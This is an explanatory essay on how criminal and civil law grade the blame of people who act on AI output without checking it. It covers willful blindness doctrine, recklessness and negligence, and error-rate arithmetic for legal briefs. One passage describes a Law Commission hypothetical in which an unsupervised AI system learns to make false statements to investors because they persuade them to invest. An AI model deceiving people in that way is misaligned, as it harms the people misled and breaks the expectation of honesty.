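# Willful blindness and blame for relying on AI output without checking it

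## The mental states that law distinguishes, and where unchecked reliance falls

Unverified reliance means acting on an AI system's output without checking it against an independent source. When the output is wrong and harms someone, the legal position of the person who relied on it usually depends on their state of mind: what they knew, what they suspected, and what they failed or chose not to find out. Lawyers use the term scienter, or mens rea in criminal law, for the mental state that a claim or statute requires. Courts developed the categories of mental state long before generative AI, for false statements and dangerous acts of every kind, and now apply them to people who pass on AI-generated text.

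The most familiar examples of unchecked reliance on AI come from lawyers. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, points to numerous advocates who used AI systems for research and then cited court decisions that do not exist. The problem extends well beyond courtrooms, and it raises the questions of how blameworthy it is not to check and who else shares the blame.

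### An unchecked report

In a hypothetical case, an office manager at a company that rents out shops asks an AI system to write a short report on a shop that interests a bakery. The report includes the sentence "The owner replaced the roof in 2021." The manager skims the report, finds it well written and sends it to the bakery. In fact the roof is decades old. The manager could have learned this in two minutes by checking the company's maintenance log, which is in a folder the manager uses every day. The bakery signs a lease that makes the tenant responsible for repairs, and in the first winter it pays $30,000 for a new roof.

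The manager knew only that an AI system had written the report and that nobody had compared it with the log. The manager did not know that the sentence about the roof was false, but had no good reason to be sure it was true, and quite possibly never thought about the roof at all. This makes the case awkward for most legal tests of fault, which start from what a person believed about some fact. The manager had hardly any belief about the roof, although finding out would have taken almost no effort.

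The sentence about the roof is a hallucination, false content that an AI system presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so if a person's birthday appears once or never in the training text, a model can do little better than produce a date in the right format. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, they calculate that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after this stage.

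The second stage refines the model and could teach it to admit ignorance. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model tuned for high scores learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked one open model for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The year a landlord replaced a particular roof is the same kind of fact. Unless the manager had given the system the log, 2021 was a guess, and nothing in the wording distinguished it from the true sentences around it.

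### The ladder of mental states

The standard American classification of mental states comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a Rutgers law review article, the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. The central provision, section 2.02, defines purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below these four and applies regardless of state of mind.

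Section 2.02 applies these definitions to each element of an offence separately. The manager sent the report on purpose, but the element in doubt is the falsity of the sentence about the roof. The table below shows how the definitions apply to the manager for that element.

| Mental state | What the Code requires | A fact that would put the manager there |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming at a result; for an existing circumstance, being aware of it or believing or hoping that it exists | The manager wants to mislead the bakery and tells the AI system to invent a recent roof |
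| Knowledge | Being aware of a circumstance, or practically certain of a result | The manager remembers that the roof is old and sends the report anyway |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do | The manager has caught the system inventing repair dates before, thinks of it, and sends the report to save time |
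| Negligence | Failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take | The possibility of error never occurs to the manager, though it would have occurred to any reasonable manager |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the mind | The law in question attaches liability to the false statement itself |

In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan used two drivers to illustrate the most culpable mental states, purpose and knowledge. The first steers straight at a neighbour he hates. The second is driving a getaway car, sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going; he would prefer a clear road, but he knows he will hit someone. Reckless and negligent people are less culpable because, although they show too little concern about a risk, they do not make "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm" (Kagan's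 opinion, quoted in the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, 2021).

The manager made no such choice, so the facts given do not show purpose or knowledge. But under section 2.02(7), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. The related doctrine of willful blindness covers someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. It would cover a manager who strongly suspected that the date was wrong and left the log closed for that reason.

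That leaves recklessness and negligence, and the difference between them can decide whether there is a crime. When a criminal statute names no mental state, section 2.02(3) requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. The manager could be reckless or only negligent, depending on whether the risk of an error occurred to the manager before the report went out.

If it did, the two-minute check matters because the Code condemns only unjustifiable risks, judged by the nature and purpose of the person's conduct and the circumstances known to them. Someone who sends an unverified flood warning because checking would take an hour can point to the danger of delay. The manager has a much weaker justification, having saved only two minutes on a lease.

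### Subjective and objective standards

A subjective standard depends on what the person being judged believed, and an objective standard on what a reasonable person would have believed or done. Knowledge is judged by a subjective standard and negligence by an objective one. Recklessness has both subjective and objective versions, which causes much confusion.

The U.S. Supreme Court had to choose between the two in *Farmer v Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a federal prisoner, alleged that officials had ignored the danger of assault in a violent penitentiary, where another inmate then beat and raped Farmer. The Court said that under civil law, people are generally reckless if they act despite an unjustifiably high risk that they know of, or that is so obvious that they should know of it. Criminal law generally requires that they actually know of the risk. The Court chose the subjective test for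 claims that prison officials had inflicted cruel and unusual punishment. In an opinion hosted by Justia, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguishes civil from criminal recklessness in the same way, and describes the risk in both as one that the person could easily have avoided.

Suppose the manager testifies truthfully that the possibility of an error never came to mind. That defeats a charge of recklessness under the subjective test, but not under the objective test if the risk was obvious. The Law Commission already treats it as well known, at least among lawyers, that AI systems hallucinate. The two tests differ less in practice because nobody can observe a state of mind directly. *Farmer* allows a judge or jury to infer from a risk's obviousness that an official knew of it, while leaving the official free to prove otherwise. A manager who had attended training on AI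 errors the week before would have trouble convincing a judge or jury that the possibility never came to mind.

The Law Commission considers a company whose AI system writes to investors with no human reading the messages. The system has learned to make false statements because they persuade people to invest. English law makes it an offence to induce someone to enter certain financial agreements by making a statement that one knows to be false, or by recklessly making a false one. The Commission thinks knowledge would be hard to prove, and perhaps recklessness too, because the company was aware that the system was making statements but not that it was making any particular statement.

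*Farmer* supports the opposite view. A prison official who knows that inmates face a serious danger cannot escape liability by showing that he did not think a particular inmate was especially likely to be attacked. By the same reasoning, a manager who knows that AI-written reports sometimes contain false statements could be liable without having suspected the one about the roof. This is only an analogy, because *Farmer* involved an American constitutional claim and the manager's case involves an English financial offence. But it seems the better view of unchecked output, since a person who sends out a hundred unread reports takes the risk with all of them, whichever one turns out to be false. The general risk would still have to be substantial.

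### The same facts in a civil suit

A prosecutor probably wouldn't pursue the case of the bakery's roof. The bakery would sue instead, and the civil law of false statements distinguishes fewer mental states than criminal law does. Prosser (1966), in *Misrepresentation and Third Persons*, divided liability into intent, negligence and strict liability.

Negligence fits the manager best. Many American courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law, which is quoted in an opinion published by the Tennessee Courts. It covers a person who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their own business transactions and fails to use reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it. That person is liable if the others justifiably rely on the information and lose money. Criminal negligence under the Model Penal Code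 requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, but the bakery need only show ordinary carelessness, and leaving the log unopened looks like that.

Fraud is a more serious accusation, and the law on it is less uniform. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had wrongly told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. The House of Lords accepted that the directors honestly believed this and held that an honest belief, however unreasonable, is not deceit. A manager who simply trusted the AI system would have the same defence.

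American courts narrowed that defence. Prosser found that all of them would extend fraud to people who know they lack a sufficient basis for what they assert. Someone who presents a thing as known, while aware of not knowing it, deceives the listener about the speaker's information more than about the fact itself. The Nebraska Supreme Court relied on this account in *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), a case about a leaking basement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*. The court added that a buyer may recover if a reasonable person in the seller's position could not honestly have believed the statement, which moves some way toward an objective test.

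The manager's carelessness could therefore become fraud if the email also included the line "We have confirmed these details against our records", because the manager would know that line was untrue, whatever the condition of the roof. Without it, the bakery would have to argue that a landlord's unqualified statement about its own building implies knowledge, that the manager realised the bakery would take it that way, and that the manager was aware of not knowing whether the statement was true.

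Massachusetts requires less. Under the state's model jury instructions, *Misrepresentation* (2021), a defendant who could easily have found out the truth and failed to do so was reckless even if he believed the statement, and recklessness is enough for fraud. How easy the check was can therefore take the place of awareness of the risk, whereas under the Model Penal Code it only helps to show that a known risk was unjustifiable. The bakery has no equivalent duty to investigate, although it could not rely on a statement that was obviously false.

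Strict liability might apply to the company but not the manager. By 1966, Prosser had counted about eighteen American courts that awarded damages for entirely innocent misstatements in the sale or rental of property. They generally limited the rule to defendants with a financial interest in the statement, which would cover the landlord but not an employee who earned no commission. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, objects to strict liability for harm done by AI because people cannot take precautions against behaviour they cannot foresee. The objection has some force when nobody could anticipate or catch a system's errors, but little here, where checking the output only required opening a file.

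### Developers, deployers and users

Others besides the manager might also have to answer for the roof. The developer is the company that builds or trains the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others, here the landlord. The user is the person who gives the system a task and acts on the result, here the manager. Real supply chains are often longer. The Law Commission lists separate steps: collecting data, training the model, building software around it, adapting it to a particular task, testing it, releasing it and monitoring it. Each step may be carried out by a different company, or one company may carry out several, and the Commission considers it unclear at present what duties each company owes to an injured person.

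The developer, the landlord and the manager could have known quite different things. The developer knows that its model hallucinates, and may know roughly how often, but has never heard of the shop. The landlord holds the log and can decide whether staff must consult it before they send anything out. The manager was the last person who could have compared the sentence with the log. The developer is hard to hold criminally liable. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that liability for helping with someone else's crime generally requires an intention to further it.

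AI agents complicate the division further. An AI agent takes actions, such as sending messages or running software, rather than only producing text for a person to use. The Law Commission's example is an agent that is told to arrange a holiday, then chooses the destination and books the flights and hotel itself. If the manager had told an agent to deal with the bakery's enquiry, it could have written and sent the report without anyone seeing the sentence about the roof. The law does not treat an AI system as a person, so a court would still have to find the required mental state in a human or attribute one to the company, even though nobody would have had the finished report and decided not to check it.

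Bathaee proposes a sliding scale for such cases. Where AI only contributes to a decision that a human makes, the existing tests of intent should still work reasonably well. Where AI acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent the system is, what constraints its creators or users placed on it, and how vigilantly they monitored it. The manager's original case is toward the easier end of that scale, because the maintenance log was enough to show that the date was wrong, without any explanation of how the model arrived at 2021.

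## What willful blindness requires

Many criminal statutes apply only to people who act knowingly. Courts developed the doctrine of willful blindness so that people could not escape liability under these statutes by arranging not to find out. Whether the doctrine covers people who skip a check on AI output, as the office manager did with the maintenance log, depends on how much suspicion it requires and whether simply not looking counts as avoiding the truth.

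### The doctrine up to *Jewell*

Wilson's *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness* traces the idea of willful blindness to forgery cases of the early nineteenth century. In a 2011 decision reprinted by FindLaw, the U.S. Supreme Court dates its appearance in English law to the early 1860s. The Court also quotes one of the first American statements of the rule, from an 1882 federal trial in New Jersey, where the judge told the jury it was a "great misapprehension" to think that people could close their eyes to every source of information and then plead ignorance. English courts still apply the doctrine, and *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, an essay by a criminal law scholar at the University of Birmingham, gives *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986) as the leading authority.

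The U.S. Supreme Court expressed a similar idea in *Spurr v. United States* (1899). Spurr, a bank president, had certified four cheques for a firm whose account was overdrawn. Certifying a cheque commits the bank to paying it, and federal law made it a crime to certify one willfully when the customer lacked the money. The Court said that a jury could presume a guilty purpose if an officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of the state of the account, or is grossly indifferent to his duty to find out.

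Spurr had evidence that he had done neither. He testified that before certifying each cheque he asked the cashier or a clerk, who told him the funds were there. Other evidence suggested that the cashier had been misreporting the account. The Court reversed the conviction because, when the jurors asked about the law, the trial judge did not explain that the offence had to be willful.

The leading modern case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In Tijuana, a stranger offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend. When they declined, he offered $100 for driving a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused, but Jewell agreed, and at the border a customs officer found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably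 something illegal in the car, but had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed that the border officers would find nothing either. He admitted at trial that he had noticed an odd empty space in the trunk and had not investigated it.

The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. A majority of the appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that people ordinarily claim to know many things they are not absolutely certain of, so awareness that a fact is highly probable can count as knowledge. It also considered deliberate ignorance as culpable as knowledge, and thought that drug couriers would exploit any rule that excused it. But the majority meant to extend liability only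 slightly beyond actual knowledge. It quoted the English scholar Glanville Williams, who would allow a finding of willful blindness only where "it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew".

Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented with three colleagues. He objected that the instruction did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico who decides to carry home a gift-wrapped package from his mother without learning what is inside, and who is entirely innocent. Kennedy also objected that the instruction did not tell jurors to acquit if Jewell actually believed there were no drugs, so they might have convicted him because a reasonable man would have searched harder. He also argued that it presented deliberate ignorance as an alternative to knowledge, although Congress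 had required knowledge. The majority agreed that a better instruction would have mentioned high probability and actual belief, but found both implied in the trial judge's words.

Much unchecked AI output resembles Kennedy's gift-wrapped package. Someone who forwards a long AI summary unread has chosen not to learn what is in it, but that choice is usually innocent. It becomes willful blindness only if something has made an error seem highly probable, and it is hard to say how probable the error must be.

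### Avoiding the truth and failing to ask

In *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), the Seventh Circuit distinguished people who avoid knowledge from people who merely fail to seek it. Nicholas Janis, a gambler, was part-owner of a small house outside Chicago. He rented it to a bookmaker he knew, supposedly for a friend, and an illegal betting business used it to take bets by telephone. His guilt depended largely on whether he knew of this plan when he agreed to rent out the house. The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer knowledge if Janis had strongly suspected the truth and shut his eyes for fear of learning it, which American lawyers call an ostrich instruction.

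Prosecutors pointed out that Janis commuted along a road close to the house and could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Judge Richard Posner held that this was not enough to show willful blindness. He wrote that ostriches, at least in popular belief, are "not merely careless birds", because they bury their heads in order not to see. If the house had stood on Janis's usual route and he had taken a different one for fear of what he might see, he would have been avoiding the truth. Janis had shown no curiosity, but he had done nothing to avoid finding out. The court ordered a new trial.

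Posner also allowed that avoidance could be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". This is much harder to apply than the example of the changed route, because a person who suppresses a question behaves the same way as a person to whom it never occurs. Simons reports in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that the same court conceded in 2006 that it generally could not see into a defendant's thoughts to tell the two apart, and that Posner disowned his wording in 2015 as a "judge playing psychologist". Posner still accepted that not asking can amount to evasion when silence is unnatural, for instance because the person is ducking a responsibility or violating a duty.

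The court has continued to treat some failures to look as avoidance. The Illinois State Bar Association's summary of the decision, *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019), describes an exporter who shipped containers that his customers had packed with stolen cars. He said he had never looked inside. The court upheld an ostrich instruction, partly because never looking, for someone with his years in the shipping business, meant cutting off his normal curiosity.

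An earlier case is closer to that of the manager and the maintenance log. In *U.S. v. Pabey* (2011), as reported by the Illinois State Bar Association, the defendant denied knowing that city workers and city money had gone into renovating his house. The workers had left receipts in an envelope at the house, and he avoided looking at them, though he could have checked them as easily as the manager could have checked the log. But the defendant had reasons for suspicion that the manager lacked. He failed to confront people he knew were city workers, and on earlier renovations he had paid such workers directly for work in their off hours.

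### The test in *Global-Tech*

The Supreme Court set out a general test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and cleared the design, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American competitor of SEB.

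SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Court held that this claim requires knowledge that the induced acts are infringing, but SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before its customer was sued over it. The Court decided that willful blindness could satisfy the knowledge requirement, even in a civil case. It identified two requirements for willful blindness on which the federal appeals courts seemed to agree. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

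The lower court had applied a weaker standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court rejected both parts of that standard, because a known risk may be much smaller than a high probability, and a person can be indifferent to a risk without actively trying to stay ignorant. The Court was keeping willful blindness distinct from recklessness. If awareness of a substantial risk were enough, a statute that requires knowledge would in practice require only recklessness.

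Pentalpha still lost. Its chief executive, a named inventor on many American patents, knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack American patent markings. The justices could think of no reason not to tell the lawyer about the copying except to be able to deny knowledge later. A law firm could do something similar by asking a colleague to review a brief without mentioning that a chatbot had supplied the cases. The colleague would probably read it for argument and style, and the firm could later cite the review as proof of care.

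Kennedy, by now on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote (opinion on FindLaw), and judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He argued that a person may think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. He also complained that the Court seemed to be using a patent case to approve the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge, without having heard from criminal defence lawyers.

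He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because juries can infer actual knowledge from people's behavior, including their attempts to avoid confirming what they already have good reason to believe. AI systems may strengthen this argument, since many keep a record of what the user typed. If a user wrote "half of these look made up" and then sent the document out, a jury might well find that the user knew, without relying on the willful blindness doctrine.

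### An honest belief that the output is right

Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code makes an exception for people who actually believe that the fact does not exist, and so does the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*. Under that instruction, jurors also may not find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The belief must be sincere but need not be reasonable. Someone who trusts a chatbot without question is therefore not willfully blind, though that trust may be strong evidence of negligence.

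This exception will probably protect many people who rely on AI. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, leads people to believe the output is correct, and someone who believes that is not willfully blind. The exception therefore has the awkward effect of favouring credulous people over sceptical ones. A lawyer who has heard the warnings about invented cases but remains convinced that the ones the AI gave her are genuine is not willfully blind, while a more perceptive colleague who doubts them and avoids checking may be.

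The Code's rule also applies only to existing facts, not to the results of a person's conduct, according to the drafters' comment that the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Jewell*. It can therefore cover whether a court decision exists or whether a landlord replaced a roof, but not whether a patient will come to harm by following AI-written medical advice. Someone who thinks such harm is highly probable does not count as knowing of it under this provision.

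Simons doubts that the exception for contrary belief makes sense. A man who thinks there is a 70% chance that a package contains drugs can hardly also believe that it contains none. At 40% he could, but then two people who had the same suspicion and both refused to look would receive different verdicts only because one of them had formed the belief that there were no drugs. The objection is logically sound, but nobody at a trial has a reliable record of the defendant's percentages. The exception also has a practical use, which Kennedy saw in *Jewell*. It reminds jurors to judge what the defendant believed rather than what a sensible person would have believed.

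Simons also points out that section 2.02(7) is not really a rule about willful blindness, because it does not require avoiding the truth. Under the Code, a user who is aware that an error is highly probable and has no contrary belief knows of the error. *Global-Tech* also requires that the user took deliberate action to avoid confirming it. This difference could easily decide a case about unchecked AI output, since the typical user has taken no such action.

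### Are the willfully blind as culpable as those who know?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that willful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge. The philosopher Alexander Sarch calls this the equal culpability thesis and writes in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that courts rarely examine it.

Simons gives a good account of why willful blindness might be as culpable as knowledge. Other things being equal, a courier who is almost certain that a package contains drugs is more culpable than one who puts the chance at 20%, because the first is willing to run a much greater risk of committing a crime. A willfully blind courier is less certain than one who knows, and so somewhat less culpable in that respect. But the willfully blind courier also has a bad reason for not being certain, which makes up the difference. Simons describes willful blindness as recklessness plus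 a culpable motive.

The argument therefore depends on the motive, and people stay ignorant for many reasons. A driver who first suspects on a highway that her car contains drugs may have no safe place to stop and search. A doctor who suspects that a patient is reselling prescribed drugs may decide, out of professional obligation, not to investigate. In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy compared a lawyer who knowingly presents perjured testimony with one who avoids learning that a client is lying, and thought it far from obvious that they are equally guilty. Some federal courts address this by requiring that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to escape criminal liability. Simons lists the First and Eleventh Circuits as appearing to do so, while the Ninth does not. Most versions of the doctrine, including the Supreme Court's, do not state this requirement.

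Sarch's solution, in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), is to base the doctrine on a duty of reasonable investigation. Webster's *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law* summarises Sarch's view as holding that willfully ignorant people are as culpable as people who know, provided they are sufficiently culpable for breaching a duty to inform themselves. This fits AI output rather well because duties to check it vary so much. A lawyer who signs a court filing has a clear duty to make sure that the cases in it exist, while someone who repeats a chatbot's account of a film to a friend has no comparable duty, even if the film would be easy to look up.

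Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, object that the comparison is irrelevant under the principle of legality, which lets the state punish only what the law has already made criminal. They argue that if a statute requires knowledge, some willfully ignorant defendants have not met its terms, and courts violate the principle when they convict those defendants for being as culpable as defendants who knew. Simons reports that Husak and Callender would punish willful ignorance less severely than knowledge. Kennedy made much the same objection about legality in both of his dissents, and courts have never really answered it except by insisting, as the majority did in *Jewell*, that "knowingly" has always had the wider meaning.

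Another argument for equal culpability, which Simons mentions as one rationale, is that the willfully blind person would most likely have gone ahead even with full knowledge. This fits Jewell, who took the job although he thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but it fits most users of AI poorly. A lawyer who learned that a case was invented would nearly always delete it, since the other side can look it up, and the manager would presumably have corrected the date of the roof. A landlord determined to get the lease signed might have left the wrong date in.

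One objection to judging guilt by what a person would have done had they known of the error is that it blames them for a choice they never faced. The test works better as evidence of motive. A person who would have gone ahead anyway had little reason to avoid a two-minute check, except to be able to deny knowledge afterwards. If they would have changed course, they had good reason to check, so skipping it suggests they did not think an error very likely.

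Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but concludes from hundreds of recent cases that it works badly in practice. Courts seldom explain to juries how much suspicion is enough or what counts as avoidance, and appeals courts almost never reverse a conviction even when they find mistakes in the instructions. He thinks courts should narrow the doctrine considerably or, preferably, stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it fairly. He also sees some merit in requiring only recklessness in these cases. Juries would then not have to look for a hidden motive, but they would convict many people who were not avoiding anything.

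### Four lawyers who did not check

Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a brief that cites ten cases. The chatbot has invented cases for this lawyer before, two of the names look odd, and the lawyer now thinks it highly probable that at least one of the ten does not exist. The drafting software includes a checker that compares citations with a database of real decisions. The lawyer files the brief without using it, and one of the cases is fake. The lawyer's suspicion largely satisfies the first requirement of *Global-Tech*, so whether the lawyer was willfully blind depends mainly on why the lawyer did not use the checker.

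The lawyer may have meant to run the checker, taken a phone call and forgotten. That would not be a deliberate effort to avoid the truth. The lawyer may also have forgotten the suspicion itself. Simons thinks that a man who put a loaded gun in his briefcase minutes ago still knowingly carries it while he is thinking about the traffic, but that a man who has truly forgotten the gun and believes it is at home does not. The lawyer was probably reckless if the suspicion was still there at the moment of filing, and careless if it had gone completely.

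A busy lawyer who thinks of the checker, remembers a deadline and files without using it has really decided not to check. Under the Supreme Court's wording, that omission should not be willful blindness, because *Global-Tech* requires active efforts to avoid knowledge and the lawyer made none. The omission resembles Janis not driving past his house. The Seventh Circuit's later cases are stricter. Posner's remark about violating a duty could apply to a lawyer, whose job includes reading the cases, and so could the reasoning about the exporter who never looked into his containers. Simons finds it troubling that a mere decision not to ask can be enough for willful blindness.

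The better view is that skipping a check is not by itself a deliberate action to avoid the truth, and that skipping it for lack of time suggests recklessness. But the claim to have lacked time has to be believable. Husak and Callender's definition, as Simons quotes it, covers people who pass up "reliable, quick, and ordinary measures" for learning the truth because they want to remain ignorant and so escape blame. If the checker takes ten seconds, a jury may doubt that the lawyer was short of time and suspect that the lawyer skipped the check for fear of what it would find.

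Now suppose the checker runs automatically and the lawyer switches it off. Like changing the commuting route, this act stops information from arriving. But Simons notes that courts appear uniformly to require that the person acted in order to avoid the truth. A lawyer who disabled the checker months ago because it slowed the computer had no such purpose. One who disables it for this brief, after noticing the odd names, is clearly willfully blind. The same goes for a partner who tells junior staff not to run it on this brief, since Simons lists instructing someone else not to inquire as an example of an affirmative step.

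A lawyer who asks the same chatbot whether the cases are real is the hardest to classify. One of the lawyers did this in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case about invented citations. Asking seems to be the opposite of avoidance, and Spurr, the bank president, argued in his defence that he had asked and had believed the answer. But he had asked the cashier and the clerk, whom the Supreme Court called the proper sources of information. The lawyer is asking the source whose reliability is in doubt, and a chatbot that can invent a case can also falsely confirm that it is real. A lawyer who does not understand this and honestly believes the answer has acted foolishly, but that belief defeats a finding of willful blindness.

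A lawyer who does understand it, but still asks the chatbot a question that cannot reveal a problem when a database that could is one click away, is acting much like Pentalpha, which sought a lawyer's opinion and withheld the most important fact. This is also close to what Jewell did when he searched the car's glove box but not the odd space in the trunk. A lawyer who doesn't understand could type the same question, so a court would have to look at what else the lawyer knew about chatbots, whether the lawyer had used the database for other citations, and what the lawyer did after getting the answer.

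## How likely an error must be before not checking is culpable

Most people who rely on AI output have no warning as specific as an odd-looking case name. They know only that AI systems sometimes make things up. Whether this general knowledge makes them culpable for not checking depends on how often errors occur, how much harm they cause and how much effort checking takes.

### One citation and the whole brief

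Suppose that 2% of the citations a chatbot produces are false, and that it drafts a brief with 20 of them. A lawyer who considers them one at a time has little reason to doubt any of them, since each is 98% likely to be genuine. The brief as a whole is much less safe. If p is the chance that a single citation is false, the chance that it is genuine is 1 − p. The chance that two are both genuine is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n citations are genuine is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is false is therefore:

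1 − (1 − p)^n

If each citation has a 2% chance of being false, a brief with 20 citations has about a 33% chance of containing a false one, since 0.98^20 is about 0.67. The table gives this chance for three error rates, along with the expected loss if a brief with a false citation costs someone $50,000.

| Chance that one citation is false | Chance of at least one false citation in 20 | Expected loss |
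|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | $43,900 |
| 2% | 33% | $16,600 |
| 0.1% | 2% | $990 |

At an error rate of 10%, a lawyer can honestly and rationally think that each citation is probably genuine and that the brief very probably contains a fake. This resembles what philosophers call the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some must be wrong.

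The relevant probability should depend on what the person vouches for. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for all 20 citations, so what matters is the 88% chance that at least one is wrong. If a prosecutor charges someone with knowingly making one particular false statement, what matters is the 10% chance that that statement is false. It would be absurd to add up risks across many documents, because every large company would then be willfully blind, however reliable its system was. A company that sends out 500 AI-written reports, each with a 2% chance of containing an error, can expect about ten bad ones and is almost certain to send at least one.

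### Errors that come together

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one false citation doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors probably cluster. The brief in *Mata*, for instance, cited six invented decisions. An average error rate of 2% could mean that one brief in ten contains four false citations and the rest contain none. The chance that a given brief contains a fake would then be 10% rather than 33%, but a lawyer who found one should expect others.

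Error rates also vary with the task. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that chatbots are most likely to fail on novel or unsettled legal questions, where the training text offers little guidance and lawyers most need help. They use a much simplified model of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier text when choosing what comes next. Their model represents neutral facts, correct legal analysis, a hard question and fabrication as lists of numbers. At each step, it outputs the kind of content that best matches a weighted average of the text so far. Given a prompt based on *Mata*, it outputs neutral facts twice, correct analysis six times and then a fabricated case.

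Restrepo and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable consequence of the technology's design. They also warn that a lawyer who finds the opening paragraphs accurate may stop checking just before the first fake. Their warning about spot checks holds even if errors are independent. At an error rate of 2%, checking five of the 20 citations and finding them all genuine only lowers the chance of at least one fake from 33% to 26%.

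The model is weak evidence about real chatbots. Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced a network with many layers to a single component. The numbers they chose also guarantee the result, because a long run of correct analysis pulls the average toward content that matches fabrication better than it matches more correct analysis, so the run must eventually end in a fabrication. They describe the hard question as the main cause of instability, but in their example the same calculation produces the fabrication sooner without it.

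Foreseeability can be shown without this model. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models guess, the publicity about *Mata* and the guidance that bar associations have issued since 2024 are enough to show that a reasonable lawyer would expect some fabrication. That helps a negligence claim, but willful blindness and subjective recklessness both require that the particular lawyer thought of the risk, which this evidence does not establish.

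### Where the standards part

Suppose a better chatbot gets only one citation in a thousand wrong, so that a brief with 20 citations has a 2% chance of containing a false one. Courts seldom say how high a probability willful blindness requires, but Simons infers that the drafters of the Model Penal Code meant more than 50%, partly because their commentary describes the Code as narrower than an Ohio law that requires only that a fact be "probable". A 2% chance is too low on any plausible reading, so a lawyer who knows the error rate and has no other grounds for suspicion is not willfully blind.

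The same lawyer may well be negligent. Under the American judge Learned Hand's formula, it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a paralegal can check all 20 citations for $300, and a false one would cost the client $50,000, the expected loss from not checking is about $990, more than three times the cost of the check. Even a check that missed one fake in six would prevent more than $800 of the expected loss.

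The result depends heavily on the $50,000 loss. If only one false citation in ten did any harm, the expected loss would drop to $99 and the formula would no longer require the check. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) uses the ratio of the cost of a wrong citation to the cost of a needless review. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of this ratio and tries values of 1, 5 and 10. In the paralegal example a check costs $15 per citation, so even if only one false citation in a hundred led to the $50,000 loss, the ratio would be about 33. Demir's values may suit a rough internal memo, but they look low for a court filing.

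On the original figures, the check is worth its cost whenever the chance of a false citation in the brief exceeds 0.6%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.03% per citation. A false citation in the brief becomes more likely than not only when the error rate exceeds about 3.4%, more than a hundred times higher. Between those two rates, skipping the check is unreasonable even though the brief probably has no false citation. As models improve, claims of willful blindness will therefore fail well before claims of negligence. Cheaper checking widens this range. If software could do the same check for $3, it would be worth running unless the error rate was below about one in 330,000 citations.

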